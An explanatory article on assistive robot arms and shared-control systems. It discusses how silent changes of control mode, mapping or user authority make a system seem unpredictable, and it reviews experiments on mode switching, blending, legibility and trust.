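# Why assistive systems that change their controls silently seem unpredictable, and how to make them legible

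## Control mappings, modes and shared control

An assistive system is a machine or program that helps a person carry out a task while the person continues to direct it. Examples include robot arms for people with paralysis, aircraft autopilots and software agents. In many of these systems, the same input can have different effects at different times. Pushing a joystick may raise a robot's hand at one moment and turn its wrist the next, because the system has changed how it interprets the push. If the system doesn't tell the user about the change, the change is silent. The user then repeats an action, gets a different result, and may reasonably conclude that the system is unpredictable, even when it is following its rules exactly.

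### Seven movements, one joystick

Kinova's JACO is a robot arm that people with limited use of their own arms can mount on a wheelchair. To put its hand at any place and any angle, the user has to control six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Three set the hand's position (left and right, forward and back, up and down) and three set the angle of the wrist. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. The joystick that comes with the arm has only three degrees of freedom, since it can tilt forward or back, tilt sideways, and twist.

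*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) describes the usual way around this, which is to divide the movements into groups and let the user control one group at a time. A control mapping is the rule that turns an input, such as a push to the left, into an action of the arm. A mode is a state of the system in which one particular control mapping applies. The JACO has a translation mode, a wrist mode and a finger mode. The user switches between them with buttons on the joystick, and a pattern of four small lights shows the current mode.

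The simpler the stick, the more modes the arm needs. Kronhardt, Rübner and colleagues (2022), in *Adapt or Perish?*, gave a virtual JACO a two-axis thumbstick and ended up with four: horizontal movement in two directions; height and roll; yaw and pitch; and the gripper, with one axis of the stick left idle. They also write the control mapping as a matrix, which makes the idea exact. Each column stands for an input and each row for a movement of the arm, so that

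motion = M · u

where u is what the user does with the stick and M is the mapping. A column with a single 1 in it drives one movement and nothing else. A column with 0.5 in the rows for X and Y moves the hand diagonally. When a system silently changes its mode, u stays as it was and M is different.

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes a user with a two-axis stick who has to change modes four times to cut off and spear one piece of tofu, even if nothing goes wrong. The user lines up the fork in x-y mode, changes to roll-pitch mode to angle it for cutting, changes to z-yaw mode to press it down, goes back to roll-pitch to bring the fork upright, and returns to z-yaw to stab.

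Herlant and colleagues interviewed three daily JACO users, who all had difficulty changing modes and said that remembering the current mode took a lot of concentration. Kinova employees conceded that forgetting it could be "a real nightmare". The users had made these changes themselves, and lights showed the result. Mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the system is in, can therefore occur without automation. Automation adds changes that the user did not make and may have no reason to look for.

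### Switching, recomputing and blending

The most limited form of help is to switch modes for the user. Herlant and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot that moved on a flat map, vertically in one mode and horizontally in the other. They used a standard shortest-path algorithm to calculate which mode would get the robot to its goal sooner from each position. In one version, the system changed mode when the robot entered a region where the other mode was faster, and the user could change back. In a stricter version, it reimposed the faster mode after every action, so a user who disagreed could take only one step at a time in the other mode. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to choose the mode from the context of the task. Automatic switching is attractive because changing modes by hand takes time and distracts the user from the task. It also leaves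 the modes themselves unchanged. There are three or four of them, and each always does the same thing, so a user who knows which one is active knows what every push will do.

That last assurance no longer holds when the system recomputes the mapping from the situation. Kronhardt and colleagues had earlier proposed a neural network that takes the image from a camera on the arm and fills in the matrix with the combination of movements that seems most useful at that point. For their 2022 experiment, they used hand-written rules instead of the network. Designers want the mapping to adapt because useful movements seldom run along one axis. To circle around a cup, the hand must travel and rotate together. Under a fixed mapping, the user has to work two inputs at once, which is possible only if the current mode offers both.

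Losey and colleagues go further and learn the mapping from recorded demonstrations. Their decoder turns the joystick input and the context (where the arm is and, in the fuller version, which goals are likely) into a motion of the whole arm. Near the tofu, up and down move the fork along a reach-and-stab motion, while left and right produce cutting and scooping. The user never changes mode, but also has no short list of meanings to learn, because the meaning of a push varies with the arm's position. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019), therefore requires a usable mapping to be consistent, meaning that the same learned action should always make the robot behave in a similar way. Even a consistent mapping can be wrong for a given person. Losey and colleagues point out that with the fork above the tofu, one user may expect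 a push to the right to stab and another may expect it to cut, so they ask users what they expect and fit the mapping to the answers.

Blending leaves the user's command intact and adds something to it. This is shared autonomy: control in which the system combines the user's input with its own action toward the goal it thinks the user has. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, explain why the system has to guess at that goal. Users could in principle announce it, but there is often a continuum of goals (where exactly to set down a glass, how large a bite to cut), and earlier work suggests that making people spell things out leads to poor collaboration. So the system starts with a set of candidates, say the tissue and the cup on a table, and gives each a probability. Every push then shifts the probabilities toward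 the goals that would make such a push likely. The leading candidate is the inferred goal, and in the common linear form of blending the arm carries out a weighted average:

action = β · (user's command) + (1 − β) · (robot's own action)

The weight β, between 0 and 1, is the user authority. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the formula. Losey and colleagues instead use a weight α for the robot's authority, so 0.8 in one paper is equivalent to 0.2 in the other.

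β usually varies. A user study by Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, indicated that the division of control should depend on the robot's confidence and on the particular user. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, authority stays at a baseline until the system is more than 60 per cent confident of the goal, and then falls as confidence rises and as the hand gets closer. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and the minimum 0.2. Far from any object, the user's push makes up 0.8 of the motion. At 90 per cent confidence, with the hand a fifth of the workspace away from the goal, their formula gives about 0.41, and the identical push has roughly half its former effect. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely.

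The argument for blending is that it spares the user effort where precise control is hardest. But Javdani and colleagues point out that it averages the user's and the robot's decisions without evaluating the result, so two plans that would each have succeeded can fail when combined. If the user steers left of an obstacle and the robot steers right, the averaged path may run into it. In their feeding experiment, a blending system that waited until it was confident of the user's goal took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and it assisted only 31 per cent of the time. Their own method, which helps toward several goals at once before settling on one, let users finish faster and with less joystick input. With the blending system, the arm follows only the joystick for half a minute and then begins to add its own motion, so a user who does not know about the threshold finds that the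 controls have changed partway through the task.

A single system can combine these methods. Losey and colleagues use both a recomputed mapping and blending, so what a push does and how much it counts both depend on the situation.

### Reading the goal and foreseeing the motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making intentions clear, although roboticists had tended to assume that the first ensured the second. Motion is legible if someone watching it can quickly and confidently infer the goal, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two inferences therefore run in opposite directions. A longer version of the work, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), gives the example of making coffee.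 If we see a person pour beans into a grinder, we infer that they want coffee, and if we know they want coffee, we expect them to pour the beans into the grinder.

Suppose a red object and a green one are side by side, and a robot reaches for the green one. The straight path is the predictable one, but for much of its length it could lead to either object. A path that swings away from the red object makes the target obvious early on, though no one would have expected the robot to take it. Handwriting can also be predictable without being legible. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but their friends would expect them to scrawl in a private diary.

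The person in these definitions only watches, but the user of an assistive arm also steers it, which changes what both terms mean.

Legibility, in its broad sense, is how readily a user can tell, from what the system does and shows, what it is doing and toward which goal. Liu and colleagues point out that under shared autonomy the robot has no goal of its own to reveal, so the user needs to read the system's inference about the user's goal from the robot's motion. In their example, the user wants a tissue, and a cup stands in nearly the same direction. The system correctly infers that the user wants the tissue and starts to help along the shortest path. The user cannot tell from this motion which object the arm is heading for, and so keeps working the joystick when letting go would have been enough. If the system had inferred the cup instead, the user would have discovered the error only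 once the arm had gone visibly off course. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the legibility of the goal as a property of the interface, since a box drawn around the object on a screen can show the goal whatever the motion looks like.

Operators and bystanders may not agree on what is legible, so Bowman, Zhang and Zhang (2020) surveyed the two groups separately in *An Intent-based Task-aware Shared Control Framework for Intuitive Hands Free Telemanipulation*. Operators, unlike bystanders, also have to feel in control of the robot.

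Unlike an observer, an operator has to predict how the system will respond to an input, such as what the arm will do if they push left. Predictability for a user therefore has to cover these responses as well as what the system will do next on its own. It can fail even when legibility is perfect. For example, a user can clearly see that the arm is heading for the tissue, but wants it a little higher to clear a glass. They give the push that raised the hand a moment ago, not realizing that the system has since changed to wrist mode, and the hand tilts into the glass.

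### What a user may be told

Transparency is the usual word for making a system's inner workings available to its user. Belsare and colleagues note that some researchers use it to mean the legibility and predictability of motion, while others divide it into what the user can perceive, comprehend and project into the future. For a system that changes its controls, it is more useful to ask which of four pieces of information the user gets.

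- **The present state.** The JACO's lights show the current mode. A box around the tissue on a screen shows the inferred goal.
- **That the state has changed.** This takes a notification, a signal that a change has happened or is about to happen. One interface that Belsare and colleagues built speaks only when the inferred goal switches, for example from a bottle to a cup, and names the new object.
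- **What an input will now do.** A display that shows this before the user acts is feedforward. Kronhardt and colleagues attach arrows to the virtual gripper, coloured to match the axes of the stick, which point where each push would send it.
- **Why the change happened.** An explanation might be that the arm went into wrist mode because the fork had reached the tofu.

A system can provide one of these without the others. The lights on the JACO are always correct, but a user watching the fork may not see them change, and a user who does must still remember what the pattern means. The arrows show what a push will do, which is what matters most at the moment of pushing. But they don't show why the mapping changed, so they do little to help the user predict the next one.

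### Trust, and when it is appropriate

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This is stricter than the simplest definition for a designer, which is the user's willingness to rely on the system. In the review's terms, willingness is an intention that may follow from the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from the intention. Other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation, also affect whether trust leads to reliance. In an experiment, a questionnaire score and the number of times a user let go of the joystick therefore measure different things, and one can rise without the other.

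Trust in automation should match what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. People who trust automation too much misuse it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse. Paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and it should be specific to the function and the moment. An assistive arm may be reliable at carrying a cup across the table but poor at estimating the angle of a fork. A user with well-placed trust lets it carry the cup and takes over for the fork.

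Silent changes make that kind of specific trust hard to achieve, because a user cannot match trust to a mode without knowing that the mode is active. Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably), process (whether the way it works suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They conclude that trust based on several of these can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. A user who knows nothing about the mapping or the inferred goal has little to judge the arm by except its responses, so a sensible change of mode can look just like a fault.

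## Finding where the user's prediction fails

Someone steering a robot arm makes a prediction with every push. They give the input that has previously moved the hand the way they want, and watch whether it does so again. After a silent change that input is wrong, but the user has no reason to choose another.

### Inverting a mapping that has changed

The mapping matrix M turns an input into a movement, and the user works it backwards. They start from the movement they want, v, and look for the input that will produce it, which in matrix terms is M⁻¹ · v (M⁻¹ is the inverse of M, the same rule run from movement to input). Nobody does this algebra at a joystick, but a practised user behaves as if they had. While the system still uses M, the two steps cancel and the arm does what the user wanted. If the system has changed to another mapping, M′, then

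movement obtained = M′ · M⁻¹ · v

The error is easiest to calculate when the mapping has rotated, so that "forward" on the stick now points to one side. The error is then 2 · sin(half the angle of rotation) times the length of the intended movement. After a 10-degree rotation, a hand meant to travel 10 cm ends up about 1.7 cm from its target, an error of 17%. At 60 degrees the error is as long as the intended movement, and beyond that the hand finishes further from the target than it started. At 90 degrees, the same 10 cm movement leaves the hand about 14 cm from its target, an error of 141%.

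People usually look at where a push ended and push again to close the gap. If the user still relies on the old mapping, each correction is rotated by the same angle as the first push. At 10 degrees, each correction leaves 17% of the gap, so the 1.7 cm miss shrinks to 3 mm and the user may never realize that anything has changed. At 90 degrees, each correction makes the gap 1.41 times as large, so the miss grows from 14 cm to 20 cm and then to 28 cm, even though every push would be correct under the old mapping.

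A change of mode is harder still to correct. If the arm has gone into wrist mode, a user who pushes harder to raise the hand only tilts it further. (Strictly, M has no full inverse here, because the stick has fewer axes than the arm has movements. The user can invert it only for the movements that the current mode offers.)

The formula compares the system's mapping with the one in the user's head, and those can differ even if the system has never changed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that clumsy users act almost optimally given a slightly wrong idea of the physics. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The researchers inferred the physics that would have made sense of those inputs, which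 amounted to a slower version of the game. Their software then translated each input into the thruster action that came closest to the result the player seemed to expect.

Agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, not a statistically significant change. Players apparently distinguished between an input that had no effect and one that had the wrong effect. The assistance also slowed the craft by 30%, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, the software had changed what the controls did, and players felt the game followed their intentions better because the change brought the controls closer to how they expected them to work.

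### A fixed rule with a hidden input

A system like this always behaves the same way under the same conditions, but only users who know what those conditions are can predict what it will do.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give a toy example of a machine that accepts two inputs, a and b, and responds to each with x, y or z. The machine has four modes, but the user's mental model of it has only three. If the user enters a four times, the machine outputs x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the user expects x, y, z, x again, but the machine outputs x, y, z, z. The mismatch begins at the second input, when the machine enters the mode the user doesn't know about, but the user notices it only at the fourth. This delay matters when investigating a complaint, because the user will describe what happened at the fourth input, and the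 log for that moment will show the machine working normally.

Bredereke and Lankenau's main case is Rolland, a wheelchair that follows its joystick until its sensors detect an obstacle, and then brakes or steers around it. Their analysis generated a sequence in which the user holds the stick forward and to the right, and the chair moves off in a fast curve. The user sees an obstacle ahead, still at a safe distance. Then the chair stops abruptly because its sensors have detected a second, much closer obstacle outside the user's field of view. In a curve, the back of the chair swings out and can hit things behind the user's head. The chair follows a fixed and sensible rule, but its response depends on both the push and the obstacle. A user who can observe only the push sees the same push sometimes move the chair and sometimes stop it. Bredereke and Lankenau describe events that a user cannot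 perceive as non-deterministic choices to the user's mind.

By their definition, a user can be surprised only if they expected something definite. A user who knows that the chair may brake for something out of sight has an incomplete model but not a false one, so isn't surprised when it does. But this user has to keep several possible outcomes in mind at once, which can quickly become too much. Even an experienced user can have a false model. The user in this analysis was Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair extensively and had seen its source code. An automated check still found that he wrongly believed the steering went back to straight whenever the chair stopped.

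### How blending shrinks a push

Under blended control, the hidden input is the system's confidence in its guess about the goal, which helps to set the user authority β. Subtracting the user's input from the weighted average that the arm carries out leaves the part that the user didn't ask for:

deviation = (1 − β) · (robot's own action − user's input)

If the robot and the user want the same motion, the deviation is zero for any value of β. A user can therefore lose most of their authority during a smooth approach and not notice until they try to do something else.

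Liu and colleagues set out their rule for β in full, so it is possible to calculate what a user would experience. In their simulation, the user steers a dot across a screen toward one of two objects. User authority starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.2:

β = 0.6 − A · D · (0.6 − 0.2)

A = (confidence − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

D = (800 − distance) / (800 − 100)

Confidence is the probability the system assigns to the leading goal, distance is in pixels, and the rule keeps A and D between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.8 and a distance of 450 pixels, A and D are both 0.5, so β is 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. At full confidence and within 100 pixels of the goal, both are 1 and β is 0.2, so the same push counts a third as much as it did at the start, when β was 0.6.

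The effect is easier to see when the user disagrees with the robot. Suppose that both command full speed.

| Situation | User authority (β) | User pushes at a right angle to the robot's motion | User pulls straight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.6 or lower, at any distance | 0.6 | Dot moves 34° away from the push | Dot backs up at 20% of full speed |
| Confidence 0.8, 450 pixels away | 0.5 | Dot moves 45° away from the push | Dot stands still |
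| Full confidence, within 100 pixels | 0.2 | Dot moves 76° away from the push | Dot keeps going toward the goal at 60% of full speed |

These figures hold for the first instant. A contrary push is also evidence about the goal, so it can lower the system's confidence and give authority back to the user. But in the layout that Liu and colleagues used, the two objects lay in almost the same direction from the start. Pulling straight back is about equally unlikely whichever object the user wants, so it is very weak evidence about the goal until the dot gets close, and the dot stays in place while the user pulls.

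Releasing an ordinary joystick means stop, but in this design it gives the robot full control. The robot's own action has a weight of only 1 − β, or 0.4 at the baseline, while the user is touching the stick, however lightly, and a weight of 1 once the user lets go. Someone who has been resting a thumb on the stick and releases it in alarm will therefore see the dot speed up by a factor of about two and a half. For a user who knows about this behavior, letting go is a convenient way to accept help.

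It is uncertain whether users would notice the shift in authority. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) found that participants could perceive differences in the level of assistance as small as 0.2. By that measure, a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 would go unnoticed, while a sudden drop from 0.6 to 0.2 would be obvious. But the rule spreads the drop over the whole approach, and people may well miss a gradual change they would notice if it came all at once.

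### A slip, a fault or a new rule

Suppose the hand has gone 10 degrees to the left of where the user meant it to go. The user's thumb may have been 10 degrees off, a worn joint may have pulled the arm aside, or the mapping may have rotated. All three look the same but call for different responses. The user should take more care after a slip, stop using the arm after a fault, and learn the new mapping after a change.

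Researchers who study movement call this the credit assignment problem. *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of spilt coffee, which can come from overestimating the strength of one's arm or underestimating the weight of the cup. *It's too quick to blame myself*, a study of object lifting, points out that people have to identify the cause of an error to benefit fully from it.

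*Did I do that?* (Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy, 2019) tested how large an error must be before people stop blaming themselves. Five people each made about 4,000 reaches across a table without seeing where their finger landed. A dot on a screen then showed the landing point, but on half the trials the researchers had shifted the dot. Participants reliably detected a shift only when it reached about 1.5 times their own usual scatter, which was 3.6 to 6.6 degrees for changes of direction. They attributed smaller errors to themselves. A 10-degree rotation is above that range, but these participants knew that shifts were coming and had to look for one on every trial. A user who is concentrating on a cup in the gripper may not notice a rotation of that size.

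The participants also judged mostly by how far the dot was from the target, and largely ignored where their finger felt like it was. When a shift happened to cancel out a bad reach, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. If users of assistive arms judge the same way, they will overlook the silent changes that help them, notice the ones that hinder them, and think the assistance is worse than it is.

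A user who suspects a problem with an ordinary arm can test for it. Slips scatter in all directions, a rotated mapping misses by the same angle every time, and movement when nobody is touching the stick indicates a fault. Blending makes these tests unreliable. Repeating a push changes both the distance and the system's confidence, so β differs between the first push and the second. In Liu and colleagues' design, the arm can also move by design when nobody is touching the stick, so that movement no longer indicates a fault.

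Users can sometimes tell what went wrong, however. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people compared several ways of controlling a robot. They complained that one assistance method "often resisted their inputs" and that another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Only the second complaint gives a cause. Those users were there to compare assistance methods, so they already had reason to suspect the assistance.

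### Learning to steer the assistance

Most systems that infer a goal from the user's input assume that people give the same input with or without assistance. Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption twice in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* and found that it did not hold.

In their first study, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball's speed made precise control difficult. Each person played for a minute with no assistance, a minute with their input and the assistance weighted equally, and a minute in which the assistance did all the steering and the keys only influenced its estimate of the target. As assistance increased, scores rose and people differed more in how they said they played. With equal weighting, 10 of the 24 described steering in a general direction and leaving the details to the system, compared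 with three when they had no assistance. When the assistance did all the steering, 18 described following the system's lead and 10 described more or less random input. One of them tried an old strategy before concluding "I was not in control", and another was soon "mashing the arrow keys". The key presses fit these descriptions, as players changed direction less when they had more assistance. People scored highest with the version they felt they controlled least, so a good score doesn't show that users can predict a system.

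In the second, harsher study, the researchers set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of candy. The assistance had no information about the cups and pulled the arm toward three arbitrary points around them. At equal weighting, the 30 participants succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The 16 who had done worst then used a slower arm with an authority of 0.8 and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best used a faster arm with an authority of 0.2 and succeeded in 10 of 20. Everyone succeeded at least once. Several people found positions over the cup where the arm would stay still by itself, although nobody had designed such positions into the system. Others began by moving the stick to see how the arm responded.

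Aronson and Short conclude that users treat assistance as part of the machine they are controlling and set out to learn its dynamics. The bubble game supports this well. The cup study shows that people can overcome misguided help, but not how much it hinders them, because every trial included it. Success improved by only 0.3 of a grasp on average between the earlier and later attempts, and some of that may be ordinary practice with a joystick. The tasks were simple, and most participants were students in technical fields. An arm with seven movements and a mapping that changes without notice would be much harder to learn.

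### When a correction counts as evidence

If the assistance is a machine that the user has to learn, one can analyse it like any other machine. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) does this with the tools engineers use for engines and thermostats. It compares the user to a driver with cruise control, who adjusts a set point and lets the car reach it. In shared autonomy, the set point is the system's estimate of the goal, and the user can't see it.

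As a user pushes toward a goal, the system's odds for that goal grow without limit, so changing one's mind takes effort in proportion to what went before. Suppose the odds start even, and each second of pushing toward the tissue doubles the odds that the user wants the tissue and not the cup. After 10 seconds the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and after 20 seconds about a million to 1. The system is at least 99.9% confident in both cases and gives practically the same help, so the user can't tell them apart. But a user who now decides on the cup needs 10 seconds of equally clear pushing toward it to get back to even odds in the first case, and 20 in the second.

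Designers can limit this by capping the odds. With a cap of 16 to 1, four seconds would always be enough, and under the authority rule of Liu and colleagues β would never fall below 0.26, just above 0.2. However, a more responsive estimate can also react to noise. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) notes that an estimate based only on the direction of the user's input is very sensitive to noise, while a smoother measure is slow to follow a change of goal. The system it describes uses a weighted mix of the two.

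Aronson and Short also find that the user can't produce some actions, whatever they do. In the bottom row of the table, for example, where the authority is 0.2, even the strongest pull can't stop the dot.

Users who have learned to compensate for a wrong guess can lead the system to make another. For example, a user might want a tissue straight ahead, with a cup 45 degrees to the right and a glass 45 degrees to the left. If the system has settled on the cup and pulls the arm toward it with half the authority, the user has to push 45 degrees to the left to make the arm go straight. But the system interprets each push as if the user were steering an unassisted arm, where pushing 45 degrees to the left would mean wanting the glass. The better the user corrects for the wrong guess, the more evidence the system collects for the glass. If it then starts pulling toward the glass, the user has to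 push right, which the system interprets as evidence for the cup.

Exploratory pushes cause the same problem. A user who senses that something has changed will move the stick around to find out what, and an inference method that assumes every input is aimed at a goal will infer a goal from those movements. A silent change therefore tends to make the system's estimate of the goal worse just when the user is least able to tell what the system is doing.

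One remedy is to interpret inputs according to how the user believes the controls work, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. In a simulation where users had false beliefs about how their actions worked, standard methods learned the wrong goals, while a method that first estimated those beliefs recovered the right ones. But this approach assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for someone who has practised on one system for a while, but not for someone revising those beliefs after a silent change. The method also has to learn the beliefs from tasks whose goals are already known, so it would need a new set of these tasks each time the system changed its mapping.

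## Judging the evidence that unannounced changes harm trust

When Herlant and colleagues let a simulated robot switch modes without warning, most participants came to prefer it. This is surprising, because people seem likely to trust a system less if it changes their controls without telling them.

A change of controls can harm users in two ways. The harm of change affects even users who know all about the new mapping, because old habits stop working and new ones take practice. The harm of silence also affects users who aren't told, because they keep using the old mapping and then have to work out what went wrong.

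Most experiments compare a system that changes its controls with one that doesn't, so their results combine the benefits of the change, the harm of the change itself, and the harm of not announcing it. Suppose automatic switching saves a user ten seconds on a task, but the user loses four seconds getting used to the new mode and another three because the switch was unannounced. The experiment will show a net gain of three seconds, but not that a beep could have doubled the gain by preventing the three-second loss. To isolate the harm of silence, researchers have to keep the changes the same and vary only whether users are told about them.

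No experiment seems to have tested whether unannounced changes of mode or mapping in an assistive arm lower trust. The closest is a 2012 study of shifts in user authority, in which cues raised trust. The claim that silent changes of mapping lower trust is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### What switching by hand costs

The three JACO arm users whom Herlant and colleagues interviewed often gave up on eating and other basic tasks and relied on their caregivers, because the tasks took so many separate movements. One had used the arm for more than three years, so inexperience did not explain the difficulty. Kinova was working on a screen that would display the mode more clearly. The researchers point out that this would help users remember the mode but would not reduce how often they had to switch.

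They then measured how long six able-bodied people spent switching modes on the MICO, another Kinova arm. After five minutes of training, each person dialled 911, poured water from a pitcher and unscrewed the lid of a jar. Switching modes took up 17.4% of their time. The researchers counted all the time the joystick was still before and after a switch, so the figure includes thinking as well as pressing buttons. Participants made more than 100 switches each on average over about half an hour, and did not get significantly faster at switching.

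The buttons accounted for some of this lost time. To reach finger mode, users had to press two buttons at almost the same moment. Switching from wrist mode to finger mode took 3.2 seconds on average, and switching back took 1.0 second. A better button might therefore recover part of the 17.4% without any automation.

### Thirteen people and a robot that switched without warning

Before automating the switches, Herlant and colleagues studied when people switch modes on their own. Fifteen people recruited online steered a simulated robot across a flat map, using the space bar to change between horizontal and vertical movement. On an empty map, they were in the mode that would get them to the goal sooner 93% of the time. On two maps with obstacles, the figures were 73% and 91%.

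In the next experiment, 13 able-bodied people aged 21 to 58 used the same maps. They completed pairs of trials, one with manual switching and one with automatic, and compared the two. In some automatic trials they could change the mode back, and in others they could not. The researchers did not tell them which trials would have automatic switching.

The first automatic switch visibly startled many participants. One said it "caught me off guard", but added that it came exactly when they would have switched themselves. All but two soon strongly preferred automatic switching. At the end, participants rated their comfort with it at 5.9 out of 7 on average, and whether the robot had switched at the right times and places at 5.7. They rarely fought the switches, and seemed to adjust their routes to get more help.

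The participants did not mind the strict version either, although the researchers had expected it to frustrate them. Some saw no difference between the two versions. That makes sense if they nearly always welcomed the switches, because they would rarely have tried to undo one and found that they couldn't.

Total time and time spent changing modes did not differ significantly between automatic switching and manual control, which is unsurprising if the system switched where people would have switched anyway. But people tended to prefer the version that felt faster to them, with a correlation of 0.89.

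There are several reasons not to read too much into the preference:

- In two of the six pairs of trials, a manual switch carried a two-second delay and an automatic one did not. Some participants may simply have preferred not to wait.
- The statistical test has 154 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated repeated answers from 13 people as independent. This makes the result look firmer than it is.
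- Eleven people out of 13 is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share of a larger population runs from about 55% to 98%.

The experiment also did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Herlant and colleagues infer it from participants going along with the switches, but going along took no effort, and in the strict version resisting achieved very little. More importantly, no participant used a version that announced its switches, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have made people even more comfortable. It does show that a silent change can startle a user who later likes the system. Being startled has no consequences on a screen, but a single surprise while the gripper holds a full glass may be enough to harm trust.

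### Why these switches were easy to accept

The software was given the goal, a green square on the map, so it could not infer the wrong one, and a participant's corrections could not mislead it. It also switched according to a model that fitted what people already did.

Unlike blended control, this system also hid little from the user. The switching rule depended on the robot's position, which the user could see, and the regions were fixed on a given map. After a few attempts, a participant could learn that the controls changed near a particular corner.

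Having only two modes helped too. If the robot moves sideways when the user expected it to move up, it must be in the other mode, and one key press fixes it. On an arm with four modes, the user can tell from an unexpected movement that the mode is wrong, but may not know how many presses it will take to reach the right one.

Herlant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only able-bodied people, in a flat world with a known goal. They also note that their method requires much more computation for an arm with six degrees of freedom.

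The language-model system from Tao and colleagues comes closer to everyday use. In their experiment, people switched modes by hand less often with it than with ordinary grouped modes or fixed switching rules, in all three trials of both tasks. This is good evidence that the system often chose a usable mode, but not that users expected the switch. The system also adds rules as a user repeats a task, so the same situation may lead to one mode on the first attempt and another on the third, and the user has to learn a switching rule that is still changing.

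A robot can help users switch modes without doing so silently. In the experiment reported in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), users could press a button to have the robot choose a mode, and the researchers told them beforehand that it would choose one that helped it work out their goal. They didn't know which mode they would get, but they knew that a switch was coming and what it was for. If users like a mode chosen this way, that is therefore not evidence that people accept silent switching.

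### New mappings in plain view

Goldau and Frese (2021), in *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, tested the camera-based neural network that Kronhardt and colleagues later replaced with hand-written rules. On a website, 23 people aged 20 to 34 steered a simulated two-dimensional robot to carry two boxes to a marker. The robot could drive forwards and sideways, turn, and close its gripper, but the keyboard controlled only two movements at a time. Under standard control, each was always one of these basic movements. Under adaptive control, the network selected movements to suit the situation and could combine them, such as driving while turning.

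Coloured arrows showed participants where each button would take the robot, and the screen displayed which control method was active. The mapping changed only while they were not pressing anything.

Adaptive control was 21 seconds faster per run on average than standard control. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated it 1.1 points higher for speed but 1.7 points lower for ease. Overall ratings were almost equal, at 3.09 out of 5 for adaptive control and 3.17 for standard.

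The gain in speed may be partly due to a weakness of the standard version. To reach the other movements, users had to stop pressing and wait five seconds for the mode to change. Twenty-one seconds is about four of these waits. Some participants asked for a button instead. Adaptive control had the same delay, but a user who already has a suitable movement has less need to switch.

Some participants complained that the adaptive mapping changed too quickly and that the two movements occasionally swapped buttons. These swaps can happen because the software ranks movements by how likely the user is to want them. When two are almost equally likely, a slight change in the picture can reverse their order.

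A swap can be even harder to correct than the rotated mapping in the earlier example. Suppose the buttons for moving the robot right and forward swap functions. A user who wants to go 10 cm right goes 10 cm forward instead, and is now 14 cm from the target. Still assuming the old layout, they try to correct this by going 10 cm right and 10 cm back, but the robot goes 10 cm forward and 10 cm left, which doubles the distance to 28 cm. The arrows would show the swap, but only if the user was looking at them instead of the box.

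Most of the difficulty in this experiment probably came from the change itself. Four participants who practised for about ten more minutes found adaptive control faster and easier than before, though still not quite as easy as the standard version.

Kronhardt and colleagues then tested the idea in three dimensions. Using their own virtual-reality headsets, 39 people moved a block with a simulated JACO arm. Everyone used a fixed set of modes and two versions of the adaptive mapping, which differed only in whether one arrow or two showed each movement.

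| Average result | Fixed modes | Adaptive, two arrows | Adaptive, one arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switches per task (20 people) | 17.9 | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| Time per task (35 people) | 47.4 s | 42.6 s | 44.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (39 people) | 40.4 | 43.3 | 40.5 |

Only the reduction in mode switches was statistically significant, and a software error had left valid counts for just 20 people. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the three versions.

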